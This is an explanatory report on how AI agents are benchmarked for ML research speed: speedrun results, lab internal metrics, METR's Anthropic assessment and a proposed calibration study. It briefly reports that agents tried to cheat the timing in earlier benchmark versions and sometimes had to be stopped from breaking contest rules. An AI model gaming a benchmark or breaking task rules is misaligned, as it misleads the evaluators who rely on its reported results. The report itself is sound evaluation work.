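The hints come in three levels. The first describes the next improvement in pseudocode, an outline of a program in simplified code. The second explains the change in ordinary language, and the third resembles a short research paper. An agent could get no hint, one of the three, the first two together, or all three.

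The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

fraction recovered = (starting record's time − agent's time) / (starting record's time − next record's time)

Record 2 took 31.4 minutes and record 3 took 24.9. An agent that starts from record 2 and reaches the target in 28.8 minutes has saved 2.6 of the 6.5 minutes between the two records, so it recovers 40% of the speedup. If its version is slower than record 2, the score is negative.

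Every task counts equally in the average, although the time saved varies greatly. Record 21 was only 3.5 seconds faster than record 20, so an agent that saved a single second would recover 28% of the speedup. Zhao and colleagues reran the human records on their own cluster so that hardware differences wouldn't distort the scores, but the late tasks are still much more sensitive to noise than the early ones.

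Researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with five search methods, which differed in how the agent branched out from earlier attempts and whether it debugged failed ones. Without hints, every combination of model and method recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. o3-mini achieved the best result, 46%, when given all three hints.

More information sometimes made the agents perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it introduced bugs when trying to implement complicated changes. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the models lacked information about FlexAttention, so they provided its documentation for the record 12 task. With it, the share of the speedup that o3-mini recovered fell from 10% to 6%.

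In a harder version, o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own previous code. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second, and none of the third. When it started the second step from the human code instead, it recovered about 60% of that speedup, so flaws in its own earlier code evidently reduced its second speedup.

All four models are long out of date, so these scores provide almost no information about current agents. The method is still useful for testing whether an agent can implement an idea someone has described, but it doesn't test whether the agent could have thought of the idea or known it was worth trying.

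### What a 1% improvement costs a person

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human engineers would make equal progress on the same problem. METR assumes that agents do better with small budgets but run out of useful ideas sooner, so people are the better choice above the horizon.

To estimate the human labor involved, METR interviewed two contributors who had set about 30% of the records. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the hours the contributors recalled, so METR raised all its estimates by 58%, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost about $2,400,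 which METR rounded to $2,500.

The model's estimates for individual records were poor. One contributor reported spending 40 hours on reading and experiments for record 46, but the final change was small, and the model's estimate was about seven hours.

The interviews may also leave out a lot of human work. One contributor, who had set 18 records, separately estimated spending about 500 hours thinking about the contest and discussing ideas. That adds about 28 hours per record, more than the 24-hour average the two contributors gave for the six records. METR's $2,500 also excludes the cost of the research papers that inspired some changes. GPU costs matter less, since each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records.

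METR's estimates nevertheless suggest that the cost of a 1% improvement stayed fairly stable while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This is surprising because contributors should find the easiest improvements first. The two contributors said their tools and intuition improved as good ideas became scarcer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### METR's six runs from record 78

METR ran six models on the contest, starting from record 78. Each agent could use four servers with eight H100s apiece and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including model and GPU costs. METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few training runs and confirm promising ones with eight runs.

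It also restricted what the agents could edit, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions. A protected program kept the time, calculated the loss from the model's predictions, and checked that the model was untrained when the clock started. An agent therefore couldn't report a false time or load a model it had already trained.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR reran their programs. Random variation in timing can produce such false gains when an agent tries many changes. If an agent tries 650 changes that do nothing, and each measured time varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best change will typically look about 0.9% faster. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, so METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times.

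After these checks, Claude Opus 4.8's speedup was about 1.5% and GPT-5.5's was about 1%. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon was $3,300. At METR's estimated rate, people spending that much would make training about 1.3% faster. With $10,000, they would make it about 4% faster, a much larger gain than Opus 4.8's. All four models with real gains had positive horizons, the lowest being $600.

The horizons change greatly with the estimated cost of human work.

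| Cost to people of a 1% improvement | GPT-5.5's horizon | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

A horizon in dollars is therefore much less certain than the measured speedup, and it isn't a precise estimate of what an agent is worth. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because they use the same estimate of human costs, but the ranking of the two models reverses if a 1% improvement costs people only $1,000.

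The agents' costs also depend on the setup. Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of spending in most runs, and METR thinks its agents used their GPUs inefficiently. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons dramatically or produced larger speedups, because the agents had mostly stopped finding better ideas.

### Would the maintainer accept the changes?

METR asked the contest's maintainer to review the main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The maintainer would have merged about 70% of them, and those changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. METR counted all of the speedup in its horizons, which would be lower if they included only mergeable work.

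The maintainer's favourite was a change by GPT-5.5 to the way the CPU prepares training text for the GPUs. The agent had noticed a delay there by examining how long each training step took, and fixing it saved about 0.4%. Opus 4.8 gave a larger share of training to the final stage, in which the model reads longer passages. That let the model reach the target about 60 steps sooner.

One of the rejected changes, from GPT-5.5, stopped updating a large part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer considered late freezing a reasonable technique, but thought this version was fitted too closely to the contest's exact target loss. A lab that wanted the best possible model would not stop training at a fixed loss.

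The agents spent most of their effort on hyperparameters. The maintainer described this as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought the results would be less useful for training other models. Human contributors more often changed the architecture or the software, though they too were finding fewer big improvements than a year earlier.

METR concluded that autonomous agents had little effect on progress in the speedrun so far. It tested agents working alone, so this finding doesn't rule out a large benefit for people who use agents as assistants.

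### Newer models on the optimiser track

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports much larger differences between models. In August 2026 the company published 153 runs on a newer track of the contest, where the goal is to reach the same loss in the fewest training steps. Agents can change the optimiser, its settings and the initial weights, but not the architecture. The time each step takes doesn't count, so a record on this track can be set without saving any time.

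The agents had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. Prime Intellect scored them by the share of this gap they closed, much as Zhao and colleagues had scored individual records. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps:

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of agent time | Gap closed |
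|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 in Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Part of Fable 5's lead comes from its longer run. After 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so the best results also partly reflect luck. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is too large for run length or luck to explain.

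The human figure is also slightly uncertain. The maintainers had not yet merged the entry it came from, and Prime Intellect judged the agents by a stricter rule, under which the starting program needed 3,290 steps instead of its official 3,250. If the human entry also needed 40 more steps under that rule, Fable 5 would have closed about 87% of the gap.

The stronger models tested ideas more carefully than the others but did not find fundamentally new methods. Almost every model tried similar ideas, most of them close to published work. The best models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. By contrast, Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

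This is good evidence that newer models are better at careful experimentation, an important part of research in a lab, but weaker evidence that they can choose an original direction. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since August, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so these results don't show what the best current models can do.

The scaffold seems to matter less here than it did for the inference-server tasks in *ISO-Bench*. *Prime Agent* (2026) compares Prime Intellect's scaffold with alternatives on three models and finds that the choice of scaffold had little effect on the final records relative to the noise. Kimi K3, for instance, reached 2,930 steps in Prime Intellect's scaffold and 2,974 in its developer's. The scaffold did affect how it worked. In Prime Intellect's scaffold, it wrote a function for testing ideas and used it to run about 90 experiments, while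 in its developer's scaffold it edited the files directly each time.

Another recent result is less favourable to agents. Prime Intellect reports that Intology, the company behind Locus, gave agents about 2.7 days on one eight-GPU server, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. That result can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 81.7%, because the models, starting points and time limits may all differ.

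### What the agents already knew

In earlier runs that METR started from record 12, the agents used later records from memory. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named value embeddings, the main change in record 14. GPT-5.5 did not mention past records but made changes very similar to three of them. METR therefore excluded these runs from its main results.

Starting from record 78 made it less likely that the models would remember later records. Opus 4.8 was the only one of the six models with a knowledge cutoff after that record, and none of them could describe later records when METR asked. But a later starting point already includes more improvements made by agents, so there may be fewer easy gains left.

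Developers may also have trained models on the speedrun itself. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, suggests that it would probably make a good training environment, because a developer could reward a model whenever it beat the record. METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models this way. A model trained this way could do very well on the speedrun without being equally good at other research, and a memory test might not detect that training.

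Access to other people's work also makes a large difference. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), agents could read new contest entries as they appeared. They did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 set a record of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. Its program relied heavily on methods that human contributors had recently published.

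The agents failed to improve on the baseline when Prime Intellect required them to propose only new ideas. The company's staff also intervened about 100 times during the project, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to restart them or stop them from breaking the rules. The May record is good evidence that agents can combine and tune other people's methods. Labs need that skill too, since their researchers read papers and build on colleagues' work.

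### How much carries over to frontier training?

The Muon optimizer is the strongest evidence of the contest's relevance. Keller Jordan and other contributors invented it for record 3, where it cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Chinese developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

An optimiser decides how to change a model's weights after each batch of text. The change to a matrix of weights combines many directions, some much stronger than others. Muon makes their strengths nearly equal, so that the weights also move in directions that would otherwise have little effect. It first scales all the strengths to 1 or less, then repeatedly applies a formula to them. One version in Prime Intellect's published traces uses:

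new strength = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

A strength of 1 stays at 1, while a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, then 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00. The program can do this with ordinary matrix multiplication, which GPUs perform very quickly, without having to work out the directions separately.

Other improvements from the speedrun have also been used elsewhere. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many recent improvements to nanochat, his later project for training small chatbots, came from the speedrun repository. With these improvements, a model trained on one eight-GPU server could exceed GPT-2's score on a broad set of tests after about three hours of training, for $73. OpenAI's original training run cost roughly $43,000, though much of the saving comes from better hardware and other research.

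Nanochat's rules for new entries are also stricter, because a change must work across models of different depths, while a speedrun entry only has to help one model reach one target. A benchmark with nanochat's rule would better represent a lab's search for methods that scale.

One famous success doesn't show that most speedrun improvements would help a frontier model. METR's note on the records cites research finding that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. We can't tell from the records alone which improvements are of this kind and which help only a 124-million-parameter model. Prime Intellect also doubts that methods from this kind of speedrun necessarily scale.

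The contest also leaves out much of the work of pretraining. Contributors all use the same dataset, so they don't have to decide which web pages to keep or how much code to include. They optimise one number, while a lab has to care about many abilities. Eight GPUs are enough to test some communication between chips, but not the networks that connect thousands of servers.

Hardware failures hardly matter either. At the rate of unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training, a 77.5-second run on one server would be interrupted about once in 290,000 attempts. A contributor can start again after a crash, so agents get no practice at recovering a long run.

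The speedrun most closely resembles the small experiments that labs run before committing to a large model. An agent that does well on it could probably help researchers test and tune ideas at that scale. The researchers would still have to decide which ideas are worth the expense of testing on a larger model, where one experiment may take weeks and they can't repeat it 40 times to check the result.

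## Do scores on public tasks track the labs' internal numbers?

An agent that does well on the speedrun can probably tune small training runs, but outsiders can't infer from this how it would score on a lab's confidential tasks. Somebody would have to run the same models on both kinds of task, and labs have published too few such results for anyone to convert a public score into an internal one yet. The best recent evidence about work inside labs comes from OpenAI's own records and from an evaluator that Anthropic let in for eleven weeks.

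### What a fair comparison requires

To calibrate public scores against internal ones, researchers need to run both sets of tasks with the same model version, agent scaffold and limits on time, tokens and attempts. In *ISO-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 4 of 15 SGLang tasks in one scaffold and 12 in another, so a researcher who changed scaffolds between the public and internal tasks could easily mistake the effect for a difference between public and private code.

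Budgets are also hard to match. An agent in *ISO-Bench* gets one GPU for two hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, at the company's list prices. OpenAI's figure for mid-August was just over $600. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports use of up to $23,000 a day. Internal results from August and October may therefore reflect different amounts of computation as well as different models.

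A comparison also needs a fair number of models. Suppose the public and internal scores of five models have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99. With 12 models it runs from 0.67 to 0.97, and even that is too narrow, because successive models from one company have a lot in common.

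Researchers also need to know which model solved which task, because the same two totals can be stronger or weaker evidence that one model is better. GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's debugging test corresponds to solving 32 of 41 bugs, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Suppose a second model solves 28. If Astra also solved all of those 28, the models differ on four bugs, all in Astra's favour. Two equally good models that differed on four bugs would split them that unevenly 12.5% of the time. If Astra instead solved nine bugs that the second model missed, and the second model solved five that Astra missed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 42% of the time.

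### Why rising scores are weak evidence

In this invented example, agents in the public test fix bugs that somebody has already described, while agents in the internal test have to find out why an experiment went wrong.

| Release | Public score | Change | Internal score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | | 30% | |
| 2 | 30% | +10 | 45% | +15 |
| 3 | 50% | +20 | 50% | +5 |
| 4 | 60% | +10 | 65% | +15 |
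| 5 | 80% | +20 | 70% | +5 |

The public and internal scores have a correlation of 0.96 across the five releases. But the public score jumped 20 points twice, and the internal score rose least both times. The release number, from 1 to 5, correlates more closely with the internal score, at 0.99. A public score is useful only if it predicts the internal score better than the release date does.

### The published pairs

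GPT-5.6 Sol seems to be the only model with results on both OpenAI's current internal tests and independent public tests of similar work. Its public scores come from *InfraDev*, *Φ-Bench* and the speedrun's optimiser track, but one model isn't enough to compare rankings. GPT-5.5 has several public scores, but OpenAI released it before introducing the current internal tests. GPT-6 Astra came out after Prime Intellect had published its speedrun results, so those results don't include it.

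OpenAI's suite is a better source of paired public and internal scores, because the company runs both confidential and mostly public tests on the same models. Astra leads on the confidential kernel test and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT. The two tests agree in this one comparison, but it is between a new model and an older one, and almost any two tests would have given the same result.

Comparing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol would be much more informative, because the newer model did worse on the confidential kernel and debugging tests. But nobody appears to have published such a comparison on *InfraDev*.

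The closest thing to a published calibration comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI ran four models on the public ExploitBench and on its internal version with newer flaws. The two versions never put a pair of models in opposite order, though GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on the internal one. The sizes of the gaps disagree badly:

| Comparison | Gap on the public version | Gap on the internal version |
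|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-6 Sol | 18.3 points | 26.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol over GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2 points | 0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol over GPT-6 Luna | 38.3 points | 5.5 points |

The public scores rank the models in about the same order as the internal scores, but they place Sol much closer to Astra than to Luna, when internally it was closer to Luna. This is partly because Astra scored 100% on the public version, which left no room for a larger lead. The two versions also count attempts differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

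Longer series are hard to assemble because the tests keep changing. Of the four self-improvement tests that OpenAI listed in December 2025, only MLE-Bench remains, with different problems and a different scoring method. OpenAI warns that results for its safety tests are generally not comparable with those in earlier system cards, since graders and datasets change. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. Public series have the same problem. *InferenceBench* rescored some old entries in June 2026, so a researcher who combined scores from different months could be comparing two versions of the test.

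### OpenAI's records of real requests

OpenAI also measures how often agents succeed at the work its researchers give them, which is closer to everyday engineering than the 41 selected bugs are. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

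These averages hide the large difference that EconoTimes reported between monitoring training runs (79%) and writing serving code (25%).

These figures depend on several estimates. For its September report, OpenAI used another agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and dropped tasks with uncertain outcomes. It is often harder to tell whether an agent has succeeded at suggesting a better experiment than at fixing a crashing script, so the rates probably describe checkable work better than research as a whole.

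The mix of tasks has also changed, as The Rundown AI points out. Suppose agents succeed at 20% of serving tasks and 70% of monitoring tasks in both March and October. If researchers hand over 90 serving tasks and 10 monitoring tasks in March, the overall success rate is 25%. If they hand over 50 of each in October, the rate rises to 45%, although the agents are no better at either kind of task.

OpenAI's figures give some reason to suspect an effect like this, because monitoring, which agents are good at, was one of the uses that had grown notably by August. But the bias could also be in the opposite direction, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement. Publishing a success rate for each kind of work in both months would help separate the two.

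OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Answers like these show how much researchers value the agents, but they are poor measurements of speed. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied on non-public internal evaluation suites.

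### What public serving tasks would have predicted

OpenAI's 25% for serving code is the figure that public tasks should be best placed to predict, since vLLM and SGLang are close counterparts to a lab's server. A reader who had looked up the public results beforehand would have found these:

| Test | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ISO-Bench*, vLLM tasks | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 18% to 46% true successes |
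| *ISO-Bench*, SGLang tasks | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 27% to 87% true successes |
| *InferenceBench* | 15 agents | 65% of runs ended with a valid server |
| *InfraDev* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% of tasks |
| *Φ-Bench* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.5% |

The last two, which are the hardest tests and use the newest model, come closest, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence. *InfraDev* has only 36 tasks, so its score has a 95% interval of about 18% to 47%, which is consistent with OpenAI's figures both for serving code and for all two-to-four-hour tasks. Both benchmarks also mix vLLM with the training frameworks Megatron-LM and verl, and OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

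The public results would have supported the more modest prediction that agents working alone would often fail at serving code. Nobody could have predicted the 54-point gap between serving code and monitoring from these results, because none of the tests requires an agent to monitor a training run. Someone could build such a test from OLMo's public logs and check whether agents do as well on it as OpenAI's figures suggest. That would calibrate public tasks separately for each kind of work, and it would require only one good model.

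### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews and a study of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

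METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

Much of the public case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

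When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The second explanation would be a serious problem for calibration, because a formula fitted to one company's models would then be wrong for another's.

Inside access gave METR three things that public tasks could not have provided. One was scores for unreleased models, which outsiders can't run on any task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

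METR could also look for causes. Having seen the compute data, it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not produced the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. A benchmark can show that an agent can speed up a kernel, but not how many kernels agents speed up at Anthropic or whether kernel speed limits progress on the next model.

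METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

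The wording mattered because of Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What the redactions cost

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

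Readers therefore can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

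The assessment is still worth considering, because METR disclosed these problems itself and published an interval and alternatives for its estimate of 1.9. But the estimate comes from benchmark scores, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR is also uncertain how well those scores reflect broader real-world ability. Inside access gave it much better information about the models and the company, but METR still had some of the same measurement problems as outsiders.

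### Work that is hard to score

Two weeks later, METR published time horizons for publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

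Models do less well where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

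Designing evaluations is part of a lab researcher's job, but benchmarks made from merged pull requests don't test it. METR's results suggest such benchmarks could overstate how well agents would do across all of a lab's work, even if they predicted the lab's coding scores perfectly.

Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate against people. Having two engineers attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work. At the $150 an hour METR paid in its first developer trial, that would cost $480,000, not including the cost of running models.

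### Can public scores expose a false claim?

Labs' internal figures are hard to compare. The Rundown AI contrasts OpenAI's success rates with Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. It weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A reader can't tell from OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% which company's agents are better. Outsiders can at least test both companies' released models on the same public tasks, without either company's permission.

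Public tasks can also disprove some claims without calibration. If a developer said its model could not find faults in distributed training code, and outsiders saw it find several new ones in Megatron-LM, the claim would be false whatever the internal score was. This matters for safety because a developer that reports low ability may be able to release a model with fewer safeguards.

Failure on public tasks is much weaker evidence. Suppose a lab says its agents complete most of its serving work, and outsiders find that the released model solves only a third of the tasks in *InfraDev*. The lab might have an unreleased model, a better scaffold, or a budget that no university could match. Better instructions alone can make a large difference, as they did for one model in *InferenceBench*. The lab could also be exaggerating, and outsiders couldn't tell from the public score which explanation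 was right.

Success on old public tasks is hard to interpret because the model may remember the answers. The most persuasive check therefore uses new tasks to test a claim about what a released model can't do. To test claims of high ability or faster research, outsiders need information from the lab.

### A study that a lab and an evaluator could run

An evaluator such as METR could calibrate public tasks with much less sensitive information than it saw at Anthropic. The numbers below are one reasonable choice among others.

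1. **Choose 12 models.** Six are the lab's own. The other six are open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which the lab can run on its own machines, so no confidential task has to leave the building. Several of the 12 should have come out within the same few months.
2. **Draw 200 internal tasks.** The evaluator picks them at random from records of what researchers asked agents to do, with a fixed number from each kind of work. The lab can exclude a task but has to record why. It must also restore the code and data as they were before the request. OpenAI has already simulated more than 54,000 such requests to look for misbehaviour, so it has some of the necessary software.
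3. **Build 200 public tasks to match.** They should involve the same kinds of work and take people about as long. Half should be newer than every model's knowledge cutoff, to show how much the older ones benefit from memory.
4. **Run everything alike.** Each model gets the same scaffold, effort setting, budget and three attempts per task. On a quarter of the tasks, the lab also tries its own best scaffold, because outsiders want to know about the agents it really uses. The evaluator checks a random sample of the grading on both sides.
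5. **Predict before looking.** The evaluator fits the relationship between public and internal scores on the eight oldest models. It then publishes a predicted internal score for each of the other four, with a margin of error, before the lab reveals the results.
6. **Compare with simpler predictions.** If the release date or a general index predicts the four internal scores just as well, the public tasks have added nothing.

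With 200 tasks and one attempt each, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, compared with about 15 points for a 41-task test. Four held-out models are too few to estimate the prediction error precisely, but enough to show if the formula is badly wrong.

The study needs 18,000 runs, 14,400 with the common scaffold and 3,600 with the lab's own. If each run costs $25 in tokens and computing time, the total is $450,000, about as much as 190 median OpenAI researchers use in a day. Preparing the tasks would probably cost more than running them, especially the internal tasks, whose outcomes someone has to make checkable.

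The lab would publish a table giving each task's number, kind of work and pass or fail result, but no description. Other researchers could then redo the analysis, which they can't do with METR's assessment. Before the runs start, the lab should also give up the right to redact the predictions, the errors and the count of excluded tasks. Otherwise it could hide the result if the public tasks proved a poor guide to its internal numbers, or a good enough guide to embarrass it.

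The calibration's usefulness would depend on the decision. Suppose a lab's threshold for extra safeguards is 85% and the prediction has a margin of error of ten points. A public score that implies 70% internally is good evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the public score implies 80%, the model could be on either side of the threshold, and the evaluator would have to ask for the internal test. Someone would also have to repeat the study for new generations of models.

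Labs may not want to take part in such a comparison, though OpenAI has said that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI could begin with OpenAI PRs, a retired test built from its engineers' merged pull requests, which is closer in form to the public benchmarks than anything in its current suite. If it ran a dozen models on those tasks and published only the passes and failures, outsiders would have their first real set of paired internal and public scores.
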